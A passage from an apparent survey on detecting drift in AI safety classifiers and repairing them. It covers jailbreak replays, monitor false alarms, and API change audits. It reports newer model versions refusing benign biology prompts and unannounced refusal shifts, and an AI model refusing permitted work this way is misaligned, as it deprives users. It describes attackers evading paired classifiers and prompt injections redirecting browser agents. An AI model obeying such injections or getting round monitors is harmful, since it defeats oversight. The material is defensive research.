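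The same limit spoiled one of the five main conditions. In 200 of the 300 long conversations, it removed the harmful passage before the classifier saw it, so the monitor was reacting to harmless padding. In a manual check, 14% to 20% of the reworded prompts and 20% to 30% of the Singlish ones were refusals from the model meant to rewrite them. Removing the refusals that a filter found among the reworded prompts changed the delays only slightly. The public jailbreaks were real, but Leong inserted them all at once and ignored their dates, so the test does not show how a monitor performs when jailbreaks develop over time.

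A monitor that estimates the classifier's errors might catch failures that don't show in the scores. Sandoval and Topcu tested their version on ten constructed attack campaigns, as part of their work on repair.

### Smaller changes and mixed traffic

Real traffic will rarely switch from harmless to almost entirely harmful. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, Leong varied the share of harmful prompts after the change. The KS monitor detected the change in at least 80% of streams only when harmful prompts made up 20% of traffic or more. CUSUM, which accumulates small deviations, reached that detection rate at 4% harmful traffic, after about 930 items. When 12% of traffic was harmful, CUSUM took 88 items to detect the change, while KS took 1,421 and detected only 55% of the changes.

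Even 4% is 500 times the share of new attacks on the invented service, where 80 a day make up 0.008% of traffic. The simulation also gave harmful prompts higher scores than harmless ones, whereas those 80 attacks succeed because their scores are low.

On control streams of 500 items, false-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. The invented service receives 2,000 times as many requests in a day, so it would get between 40 and 190 false alarms a day at these settings if each block of 500 were an independent trial. These rates may be too low, because every control stream contained the same 500 prompts, which Leong had also used in calibration.

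Mixed traffic caused more false alarms. Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including general chat, programming and creative writing, and scored them with DeBERTa. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on a representative sample lowered it to 2.6%. A live service could be harder to monitor, because Leong had first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts.

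It is unclear whether CUSUM handles mixed traffic well. Its false-alarm rate reached 100% in one run but rose only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two results.

An earlier version of the paper claimed that a betting test detected weak changes better than KS. Leong withdrew the claim because the betting test had used 500 reference scores and KS only 100. In streams where harmful prompts rose gradually to 30% of traffic, KS caught 4 of 10 changes with 100 reference scores. With 500, it caught all 10 and was faster than the betting test. Operators comparing tests should therefore give them the same reference data.

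### A correction that failed without warning

After an alarm, Leong's method is meant to adjust to the new traffic without new labels. It uses a threshold, separate from the one for blocking, to decide whether the classifier's score is strong enough to rule out "safe" or "unsafe". If the score rules out exactly one label, the system returns the other. Otherwise it abstains. Leong set this threshold on 300 labelled examples so that the coverage, the percentage of cases in which the correct label is not ruled out, would be about 90%.

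Changes in traffic can lower coverage. Llama Guard's fell from 89% to 17.5% on the reworded prompts. The correction gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new traffic, as WATCH does, and then recalculates the threshold. To estimate the weights, it trains a logistic regression to distinguish old texts from new ones using their embeddings, the classifier's numerical representations of the texts. Old examples that the regression scores as likely to be new get high weights.

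For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the logistic regression classified no old example as new. Their embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers per text, and with only a few hundred texts, a logistic regression can usually separate two groups perfectly, even if the differences it finds are accidental. Practically every old example therefore got the minimum weight of 0.1, and because the weights were almost all equal, the correction had almost no effect. Llama Guard's coverage on the reworded prompts rose by only 1.5 percentage points, to 19%.

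The failure produced no error message, and a common check would have made it look like a success. The effective sample size is

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each example. A low value warns that the result depends on a few heavily weighted examples, so a high value normally looks healthy. Here the ESS was about 300, the highest possible value, because the weights were all the same.

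Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers before estimating the weights largely solved the problem on the public jailbreaks. Llama Guard's coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, and ShieldGemma's from 69.0% to 89.5%. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again. The correction raised DeBERTa's coverage from 39.5% to 78.5% on the reworded prompts without compression, but by only two percentage points on suffixes.

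High coverage does not guarantee useful verdicts, because a system that never ruled out either label would have 100% coverage and abstain on every prompt. Leong did not measure how often the corrected system abstained. The labelled examples were also all harmless, while the new prompts all counted as harmful. Reweighting can't supply the missing harmful examples, so an operator would still need to label some of the new traffic.

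### Checking with a second model

In the test described earlier, Llama Guard flagged 37 of the 49 suffix attacks that DeBERTa had scored as safe. Leong also added random suffixes of the same length to the same prompts, and Llama Guard flagged only 6 of those. The attack, rather than strange-looking text, therefore caused most of the disagreement. Text-Moderation flagged 46 of the 49 attacks, even though it has the same architecture as DeBERTa. Using Llama Guard and Text-Moderation together as second classifiers caught 48.

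These detection rates come with many false alarms. Leong set the disagreement threshold so that 5% of clean inputs would exceed it, which would be about 50,000 requests a day on the invented service. GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model, flagged 41 of the 49 attacks, and 31 of 49 when the harmful prompts were in Spanish. It wrongly flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts, which would be about 7,000 a day on the same service.

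In another test, GPT-4o mini was the main classifier and GPT-4.1 the second. Their disagreement flagged only 1 of 50 harmful prompts because both models judged the content harmful, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.78. The other 49 prompts did not necessarily get through, since the main classifier can block prompts that it recognises. But an operator can't use disagreement between classifiers to measure how much harmful traffic it receives.

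Leong also tested attackers who took the second classifier into account, using closely related versions of one model. Attackers with full access to both classifiers ended with both scores below the blocking threshold on 11 of 20 prompts. Some of those prompts had scored low from the start, but of the 13 that both classifiers had originally recognised as harmful, 6 got through. Attackers who also tried to keep the two scores close together failed on 14 of 20 prompts with one pair of classifiers, but on only 3 of 10 with another. None of Leong's measurements of the second classifier, including its confidence, predicted when it would stop such an attacker.

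### Reasoning models that return no score

Leong first encountered the problem of reasoning models returning empty replies in a trial of 31 language models as second classifiers. Twelve seemed to rate every prompt as extremely dangerous, including the harmless ones. Many of these models had used their entire 16-token limit on hidden reasoning, and the test software had recorded their empty replies as scores of 1.0. Leong had initially suspected that the models' training caused the high scores.

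With a limit of 500 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave valid scores in 299 of 300 attempts and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. Leong estimates that o3 needs about 59 tokens to return a valid score for 90% of simple harmless prompts, and about 164 for harmful prompts with suffixes. But GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini returned no valid score for any of ten adversarial prompts, even with at least 200 tokens.

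All these results come from a single-author preprint that no one has independently replicated yet. The latest version lists 19 corrections, including two errors in the detector code. After fixing the code, Leong reran all 800 experiments, and the detection rate changed only from 86.6% to 86.8%. Leong's preregistered plan called for 3,600 runs and more realistic kinds of change. Several follow-up experiments, including the tests of attackers who try to keep scores close together, used a fifth or less of their planned samples, and Leong describes these experiments as exploratory.

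### When the underlying representation changes

A model update can change the embeddings that a classifier reads, even if the traffic stays the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this with 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They trained a logistic regression to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings. They then kept the classifier fixed and altered the test comments' embeddings with random noise, a shift in one fixed direction or a rotation. σ is the size of the change relative to an embedding length of 1.

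Changes below σ = 0.01 lowered AUROC by less than 5%. At σ = 0.028, AUROC fell from 85–90% to just under 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and Sahoo and colleagues report that 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. The paper also reports that 38.4% of all verdicts were confident errors and 48.3% were errors of any kind, which would put the share closer to 80%.

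They explain that a logistic regression multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Small random errors in hundreds of numbers can together outweigh the original signal and push the total to the wrong side of zero. But the classifier's confidence depends on the total's distance from zero, which the errors do not systematically reduce.

Sahoo and colleagues call these failures silent because an average confidence of 0.73 looks acceptable. But an operator who compared it with the reference period should notice the fall. Confidence in a choice between two labels lies between 0.5 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.25. The average of 400 items therefore has a standard error of at most 0.0125, and a fall of 0.12 is almost ten times as large. The comparison would show that something had changed, but the operator would need labels to measure the classifier's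 current accuracy.

There are also problems with the claim that tiny changes cause the collapse. Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as a turn of about one degree. That is right for a shift in a fixed direction. But random noise of 0.02 in each of 896 numbers has a total length of

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. A shift in a fixed direction, on the other hand, adds nearly the same amount to every raw score, so it should leave the ranking and the AUROC almost unchanged. Sahoo and colleagues report a collapse for that shift too, and their explanation about accumulating noise does not account for it.

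The real model updates in Shire and Kim's experiments barely changed AUROC. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated changes may not resemble real updates. They tested only one type of classifier, with one random seed. They found that toxic and harmless comments were about 20% less distinct in the embeddings of an instruction-tuned model than in those of a base model. But the instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model had 0.6 billion, so the difference may have nothing to do with instruction tuning. Their advice to test the classifier on fresh labels after every model update is sensible even if the collapse is less sudden than they report.

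### Stopping a response while it unfolds

In a workshop paper, Schirmer and colleagues tested their single-threshold alarm for individual responses and conversations, without any constructed drift in the traffic. A second model repeatedly scores the text so far, and the alarm goes off if the score drops below a threshold set on labelled sequences. With 99 safe sequences and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, for example, the basic version uses the highest threshold that flags at most four of them. A stricter version adds a safety margin in case the labelled sequences happen to be unrepresentative.

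They compared these thresholds with two versions of e-valuator, a sequential test that Sadhuka and colleagues proposed in 2025. It trains a separate model for each step of a sequence to estimate how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed sequence than in a successful one.

One experiment monitored Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B as they worked on mathematics problems. Claude solved 90% of them and Mistral 26%. All methods kept false alarms within the chosen limit, except one version of e-valuator, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral. The e-valuators tended to catch more of the wrong solutions, but much later than the simple thresholds, which raised their alarms about halfway through a solution.

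Detection of harmful content depended heavily on the model that supplied the scores. On FineHarm, a dataset of single responses, Schirmer and colleagues used scores from a model trained to detect harm in unfinished text, and the thresholds caught nearly all harmful responses. On conversations in which human testers had tried to provoke harmful answers, they used scores from Llama Guard, and the monitors caught less than 80%. Scores that took less computation also did worse. On Mistral's mathematics solutions, with a tolerated false-alarm rate of about 30%, thresholds on a specialised model's scores caught more than 90% of failures, while thresholds on Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half.

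An operator can also set the threshold to limit missed detections, an option e-valuator does not offer, but must then accept however many false alarms result. Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be too high for the invented service. If it monitored each request separately, it would interrupt about 50,000 harmless requests a day to catch at most 1,000 violations.

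## Replays of dated traffic and repeated tests of live systems

A replay tests a detector on prompts with real dates instead of constructed drift. The researcher trains the detector on the earliest prompts, runs it on the later ones in order, and counts its mistakes. Piet and colleagues used a replay to find the rise in missed jailbreaks described earlier, from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Outsiders can also test a live system repeatedly with probe prompts.

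### How the 2023 replay simulated its jailbreaks

The dataset covers February to December 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests. The benign requests come from WildChat, a log of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come mainly from forums such as Reddit and Discord, and the researchers checked them by hand. The other 3,000 are partly simulated.

The simulation uses JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. From 188 archived copies of the site, Piet and colleagues collected 76 templates, each with a slot for a harmful request. They had no record of how often anyone used each template, so they estimated its popularity from votes:

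1. Estimate every template's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for each day by interpolating between archived copies.
2. Leave a template out until the day on which its net votes peaked.
3. Draw ten jailbreaks for each day. About half the draws imitate novices, who choose in proportion to net votes. The rest imitate experienced users, who choose in proportion to how fast the votes are rising.
4. Put a different harmful request into each slot.

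The wording of the jailbreaks is therefore real, but their frequency depends on a guess about how people choose them. The second step also removes the period when only a few people know about a jailbreak, which is when an operator most wants to find it.

The dataset has few independent attacks for its size. A 28-day window contains about 360 jailbreaks, so a miss rate of 5.5% means about 20 missed prompts. One or two popular templates could account for all of them.

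### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues tried to prevent the decline without new human labels. They trained a detector on the first month of data, using labels that people had checked. Each week, they used the current detector to label the new prompts, added those prompts to the training data, and trained a new detector on all the data so far.

With each detector set to wrongly flag 0.1% of benign requests, the one that was never retrained missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period. Retraining weekly on the detector's own labels cut this to 0.3%, the same as using the true labels. Across ten repetitions, the uncertainty was about two percentage points for the fixed detector and less than 0.1 percentage points for the retrained ones.

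Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's detector still recognised most of the new ones, so its labels were nearly all correct. The method did much worse with less initial data, as these miss rates show (with 0.3% of benign requests wrongly flagged):

| Initial labelled data | Retraining interval | No retraining | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
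| One week | Weekly | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Attempts to save computing power also made the results worse. A detector retrained on only the half of the data it was least certain about missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly more than the detector that was never retrained. Retraining only the model's final layer on the detector's own labels also gave worse results than not retraining.

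About one in six prompts in this dataset is a jailbreak, compared with one violation per thousand requests in the hypothetical service. About half of that service's blocks are mistakes, so self-training there would start from much less reliable labels.

### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

A completely new kind of jailbreak may look harmless to the detector, which would then label it as harmless in the next round of training. Piet and colleagues therefore developed a second method, active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does to a model:

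1. Check the chatbot's response with OpenAI's moderation tool, and continue only if the tool classifies the response as harmful.
2. Ask a language model to separate the prompt into a template and the harmful request inside it.
3. Put ten other harmful requests into the template, one at a time. Each asks for a different kind of harm, such as violence or malicious software, and a model would normally refuse it.
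4. Send the ten prompts to a small language model, Mistral-7B, and check its responses with the moderation tool.
5. Classify the template as a jailbreak if the responses contain at least five kinds of harm.

The final step distinguishes a reusable jailbreak from a prompt that produces only one kind of harmful text. For example, a long erotic story might make the model continue the story whatever request someone inserts. All ten responses would then contain the same kind of harm, so the prompt would not count as a jailbreak.

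Active monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of benign requests and missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 4.1% as the share caught, but the results table has 95.9%. Among all attempted jailbreaks, including those with harmless responses, the method missed 18.5%.

The 4.1% figure is probably too low for jailbreaks that work. If the moderation tool misses a harmful response in the first step, the jailbreak counts as a failed attempt and is left out of the calculation. When Piet and colleagues retested jailbreaks whose original responses had seemed harmless, some worked with other requests.

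The method helps most against unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tested it on AutoDAN and GCG, two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were not in the dataset. Among prompts that produced harmful responses, active monitoring caught 51% of the AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the GCG attacks, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-trained detector.

On the invented service, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean nearly 10,000 wrongly flagged requests a day. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new threats for analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the detector's training data. Active monitoring runs only after the chatbot responds, so it cannot prevent the first harmful answer unless the service holds the response back.

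### Attacks that the replay leaves out

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector or do not try to evade it. They also include only human-written jailbreaks that fit in a single message and work with many different requests. This leaves out conversations that build up to a harmful request over several messages. It also leaves out prompts written for one particular purpose, which is partly why the researchers removed more than a thousand role-play prompts from the forum data. They acknowledge that these other attacks might drift differently.

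In *BrowseSafe++*, a more recent study, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how much difference an attacker's response can make. They collected prompt injections, which are instructions placed in a webpage, sometimes hidden, to redirect an AI agent that reads it. They then trained a small detector on these attacks and used it to protect an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, and 1.4% of those attacks succeeded.

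The researchers then let an automated attacker revise each failed injection, using feedback on what the agent had done. Within 64 attempts, it succeeded on 84.2% of 1,024 tasks, nearly always with a page that the detector had passed. Without the detector, it succeeded on 93.6%. Few real attackers would get such detailed feedback, but the gap between 1.4% and 84.2% shows that a replay of recorded attacks may be a poor measure of how often attackers succeed when they can keep trying.

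### Whether attacks still change slowly

Chen and colleagues' data also show how attacks have changed more recently. Most of the injections come from webpages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers classified each injection by type of attack, position on the page and goal, and counted combinations that had not appeared in any earlier quarter. The last column below is the number of new combinations divided by the number of distinct injections.

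| Quarter | Distinct injections | New combinations | New combinations per 100 injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 | 12.8 |
| October–December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 | 2.1 |
| January–March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 | 1.0 |
| April–June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 | 1.0 |
| July–21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 | 0.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks keep diversifying. They argue that larger samples do not explain the growth in combinations, because the number of injections did not rise steadily from quarter to quarter. But the running total of combinations can never fall, and it would grow even if attackers never changed their habits, because more data would turn up rare combinations for the first time. The second quarter of 2026 had 70% more new combinations than the first, but also 74% more injections.

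The share of attacks that tried to give the agent a new role rose from 21.4% in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. This looks more like gradual change within known categories than a series of inventions, although injections in the same category can be worded very differently.

The dataset could miss new attacks because of how its pages were selected. A page was included only if the agent's classifier flagged it or it matched one of 25 text patterns, and three language models then judged by vote that it contained an injection. Researchers could use the dates to train a detector on injections from 2025 and test it on those from 2026, but Chen and colleagues do not report such a test.

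Evidence of faster change comes from a guardrail that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six kinds of threat that got past it between April and June. Three disguised a request by rewriting it in classical Chinese, using mathematical symbols or framing it as role-play. The other three were kinds of harmful content that the guardrail did not yet cover, such as help with gambling. The researchers chose the six from a larger set of threats, so the number is weak evidence of how often such failures occur. Role-play was already common in the jailbreaks of 2023, so some of these threats were new to the guardrail but not newly invented.

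If attackers switch suddenly to a new method, slow retraining may not be enough. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) developed an alarm for this case in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*. It measures how unusual a prompt's internal representation would be for each known attack method, and averages this evidence over the last ten prompts. The alarm is triggered if even the best-fitting method's average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. It is designed to ignore a switch from one known method to another.

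The alarm's detection rate for unseen methods was 45.8%. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream reached 64.8%, but attacks from before the switch can keep influencing it for longer. Qian and colleagues built the streams from attack prompts alone, so a live service would first have to separate attacks from ordinary requests.

### Early tests of ChatGPT

Repeated testing of live chatbots began soon after ChatGPT became popular. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions. Because it covered only two dates, the comparison could not show whether the changes were sudden or gradual.

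*ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT monthly and found that results shifted between March and April and again between June and July, but stayed stable between April and May. On one reading-comprehension test, for example, the score fell from 58.1% in March to 48.2% in April. Such step changes suggest that the provider had updated the model, although the researchers could not confirm this from outside.

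### Changes in what models refuse

Later studies concentrate on refusals. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked models every two weeks to repeat 3,121 passages from Wikipedia, covering 421 social issues in 52 categories. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek and OpenAI's moderation tool, and found refusal rates from 1.2% to 3.9%.

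The tests confirmed OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less often than earlier models. They also revealed unannounced changes. GPT-4.1 refused many more passages about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began to refuse passages about medication abortion in early September. Dai and colleagues mention political events at the time as possible explanations, but they have no evidence of the cause.

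Categories contain 60 passages on average, so one more refusal in a category of that size raises its refusal rate by 1.7 percentage points. An auditor should therefore repeat the affected prompts before concluding that a policy has changed. Because encyclopedia articles are mostly harmless, the tests can detect increased over-blocking but provide almost no evidence about missed violations.

*RefusalBench* (2026) used repeated trials to separate real changes from random variation. The researchers sent 141 prompts about biological research five times to each of three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4.5, 4.6 and 4.7). Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, only six of about 700 matched trials differed in outcome, three in each direction. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had usually answered, and answered none that version 4.6 had usually refused.

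The comparison relies on McNemar's test, which ignores prompts whose outcome stayed the same. If the update had no systematic effect, each changed prompt would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. The chance that all 23 would change in the same direction is

2 × 0.5²³ ≈ 1 in 4 million

The test is less sensitive to small changes. The researchers made three comparisons, so they lowered the significance level for each to 1.67%. At that level, at least seven prompts must change in the same direction for the test to detect a change, since 2 × 0.5⁷ ≈ 1.56%. An update that changed the outcome for fewer than seven of the 141 prompts (about 5%) would go undetected at the prompt level.

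Of the 23 new refusals, 21 involved prompts that the researchers considered benign, and the other two were borderline. The newer version had become stricter without refusing any additional harmful requests.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases and found substantially fewer standard refusals in the newer GPT and Claude models than in their predecessors. The study's raters put refusals in the lowest category of harm, so a model that refuses often can get a good safety score even if its other answers are poor. Counting refusals separately makes it possible to tell whether a good score comes from frequent refusals or from the model's other answers.

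### Detecting silent changes through an API

Comparing refusals takes many prompts and shows only one kind of change. To detect any change in a model with few tokens, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses "border inputs", for which the model's two most likely first tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. If the two leading tokens differ in score by Δ and all others are far behind, the probability of the leading one is

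p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens with tied scores each appear half the time. If an update moves their scores apart by only 0.05, the leading token appears 99.3% of the time. For an ordinary input with a gap of 1 between the scores, the same change would have no visible effect, because the leading token appears practically every time either way. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change to the model becomes easy to detect with an exact tie and nearly impossible to detect without one.

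An auditor can find border inputs without access to the model's internals. The auditor sends random inputs three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those whose first output token varies. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services tested. The auditor then samples these inputs repeatedly and compares later results with the originals. For example, if two tokens used to appear equally often, an unchanged model has only a 0.2% chance of producing the same one ten times in a row.

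The researchers tested the method on 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. On a benchmark of small, deliberate changes to models, it performed about as well as the best methods that require token probabilities. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the output text.

An alarm does not show whether the change matters for safety. New hardware or software could break a tie and trigger one. The method would also miss a problem if an operator weakened a separate safety classifier without affecting the model's responses to these random inputs. It is best used to decide when to run more specific tests, such as the probe prompts described earlier.

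### When only some requests change

A change that affects only some requests is much harder to detect. According to the same paper, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. Suppose a model gives a certain answer to a test prompt half the time, and a faulty version never gives it. If every request goes to the faulty version, five queries are enough to raise an alarm, because the original model would give five other answers in a row only 3% of the time.

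If 16% of requests go to the faulty version, the answer's frequency falls from 50% to 42%. The auditor needs about 240 queries to detect this 80% of the time with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If only 1% of requests are affected, the auditor needs about 62,000, because halving the affected share roughly quadruples the number of queries needed.

A dishonest provider could exploit this by sending a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to detect such substitution with one response per prompt. It ranks each response among many from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The auditor's prompts should look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't recognise them and send them to the genuine model. But the auditor needs a copy of the model to run, which is unavailable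 for most commercial chatbots.

The method in *You've Changed* (2025) needs only the text of earlier outputs. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distributions of measurable text features. To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers replaced an increasing fraction of one model's outputs with another's and repeated the test.

An auditor who tests a model only through its API may get results that don't apply to the chatbot most people use. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. Through the web interface, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 attempts. Through the API, the same version never refused and gave a score of 25 every time.

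GPT-5.1 Chat refused the request through the API in 6 of 20 attempts on one date and 3 of 20 on another. If the true refusal rate had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 45% of the time, so the drop is no evidence of a change.

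## Experiments on repairing the rules after an alarm

After an alarm, an operator knows that a signal has changed, but not whether the rules are failing or which part to fix. Researchers have tested several ways to diagnose and repair the rules, nearly all on simulated drift. Most of the repairs caught more violations, but some of the gains look weaker given the test sets used and the harmless requests that the repaired system blocks.

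### From the alarm to a new reference period

Suppose an alarm goes off at the invented service because blocks under the account-access rule have fallen from 400 to 320 a day. A full repair has six steps:

1. The operator notes when the alarm went off and saves the traffic, the scores and the version of every component.
2. People or a trusted model audit recent traffic. The sample must include passed requests, because flagged ones cannot reveal misses.
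3. The operator compares the errors with those from the reference period and looks for the cause.
4. It chooses a remedy, such as a new threshold, a retrained classifier, clearer wording in the policy, or a rollback (a return to the previous version of a component).
5. It tests the repaired system on labelled items that played no part in the repair.
6. After release, it collects a new reference sample and recalibrates the alarm, since the repair itself changes the scores.

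The remedy depends on the cause:

| What the audit and tests find | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Probe prompts get different outcomes from before | A component changed | Roll back the component, or reset the threshold for the new version |
| Most errors are on unfamiliar but harmless topics | A new mix of requests | Retrain the classifier on newly labelled examples |
| The same request now needs a different verdict | The policy or the world changed | Revise the wording, relabel old examples and retrain |
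| Misses share a phrasing or format | Evasion | Retrain the classifier on the attack and variants of it |
| Verdicts follow the wording, but victims report harm | Gaming | Change the wording, or ask for evidence from outside the conversation |

Moving the threshold is quick, but it helps only if the missed violations score just below it. In the earlier example, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 blocked eleven times as many harmless requests.

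The choice also depends on how urgent the problem is. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers jailbreaks that could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It lists four considerations: whether the jailbreak is public, how well it works, what each remedy would cost, and how it would affect legitimate users. The company expects that it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, while a new kind of defence takes weeks to months. If the invented service needs five days to detect a fall in its catch rate and ten more to repair it, about 1,200 additional violations get through in those 15 days.

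Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that could aid cyberattacks, which it published with details of the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. The scale rates how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that revealed a serious software flaw would rate highly if no other tool could find the flaw, but would rate zero once ordinary scanners detected the flaw.

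### Separate error estimates for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts

Sandoval and Topcu's method, Regime-Conditional Verification, usually leaves the classifier unchanged and repairs a small layer of linear probes on top of it. The probes estimate the probability that each verdict is correct. If the estimate falls below 0.5, the method switches the verdict from pass to block or vice versa.

"Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate probes because signs of harmful content suggest that a "safe" verdict is wrong but that an "unsafe" verdict is right. A single linear probe would have to give those signs the same weight for both verdicts.

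A shared calibration, which converts a probe's raw score into a probability, has a similar problem. Suppose that at raw score u, a share w of the items have "safe" verdicts. If q_s and q_u are the shares of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts at that score that are correct, the best shared estimate is

m(u) = w q_s + (1 − w) q_u

With w = 0.9, q_s = 0.98 and q_u = 0.6, the estimate is about 0.94 for every item, which is nearly right for "safe" verdicts but far too high for "unsafe" ones.

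Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers on two English datasets, with ten random splits of each. Separate probes gave higher adherence than a shared probe in all 60 comparisons, by an average of 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points depending on the classifier and dataset. Adding separate calibration changed average adherence by less than 0.03 points, so nearly all the benefit came from the separate probes.

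The full method raised adherence in all six combinations of classifier and dataset, compared with the uncorrected classifiers. The largest gain was from 78.7% to 92.0%, for a classifier called Beaver. The method caught between 29% and 81% of the violations that the classifiers had missed. Over-blocking fell in three combinations and rose by up to 7.0 percentage points in the other three.

These figures measure agreement with the language model that served as judge. When Sandoval and Topcu used human labels instead, adherence rose in four combinations and fell in two. The larger fall, from 98.7% to 95.7%, was for the WildGuard classifier on a dataset that included some of the classifier's training data. The judge agreed with the human labels on only 93.0% of that dataset, so the corrections moved the classifier towards a judge that was less accurate than it was. An operator should therefore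 compare both the judge and the classifier with human labels before using one to correct the other.

### Detecting the simulated campaigns

For the drift experiments, Sandoval and Topcu used Llama Guard 3 and ten categories of harm, including fraud, disinformation and violence, that they had left out of the probes' training data. Each stream began with 2,000 ordinary items. Over the next 19,000 items, the share from one category rose steadily from zero to 30%. The paper calls these streams attack campaigns, although nobody was adapting to the classifier.

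The monitor counts how many verdicts have an estimated probability of being correct below 0.5 and how many below 0.95, with separate counts for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. It accumulates evidence that each count has increased, much as CUSUM does. The 0.95 count makes the monitor more sensitive, because it includes verdicts that have become slightly doubtful but the method would not yet reverse.

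The monitor detected all ten campaigns in all 100 runs. At detection, a median of 11.5% of incoming items came from the campaign, and in a typical run about 420 campaign items had already arrived. The monitor also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 clean runs, which is within the 30% the researchers had allowed. But the invented service receives 19,000 requests every 27 minutes, so at the same rate it would get about eight false alarms a day.

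A Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor on the classifier's ordinary scores did nearly as well as the probes. It also detected every campaign, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. The probes were therefore only slightly better at detection on this test. Their main benefit is that an operator can retrain them with few resources after any monitor raises an alarm.

### How much the repairs repaired

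Sandoval and Topcu then ran 100 drift episodes from alarm to repair. After each alarm, an audit supplied 300 labels from traffic with the same mix as when the alarm went off. They retrained the probes on these labels and tested them on 300 others. They accepted the repair if the catch rate was no more than five percentage points below its level before the drift and over-blocking was no more than five points above its own. Otherwise, they added another 300 audit labels and tried again, up to four times.

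The method repaired 79 of the 100 episodes within this budget, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used per episode was 600, including the test, and the maximum was 1,500. When the researchers continued the audits until the data ran out, the method repaired 87 episodes. The other 13 never passed, even with 1,817 to 3,720 audit labels.

An episode counts as "repaired" if the system passed the test, whether or not the update improved it. The new probes caught more violations than the old ones in 44 of the 79 repaired episodes, the same number in 27 and fewer in 8. In the 35 episodes where the new probes did no better, the old ones must already have met the required catch rate on the same test items. The median improvement across all 79 episodes was 1.4 percentage points.

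The test was also too small to measure such changes reliably. In one episode, only 47 of its 300 items were violations, so each violation moved the catch rate by 2.1 points. With a catch rate of about 76%, the standard error is

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 47) ≈ 0.062

or about six points, which is more than the five-point tolerance. A system could easily pass or fail by luck.

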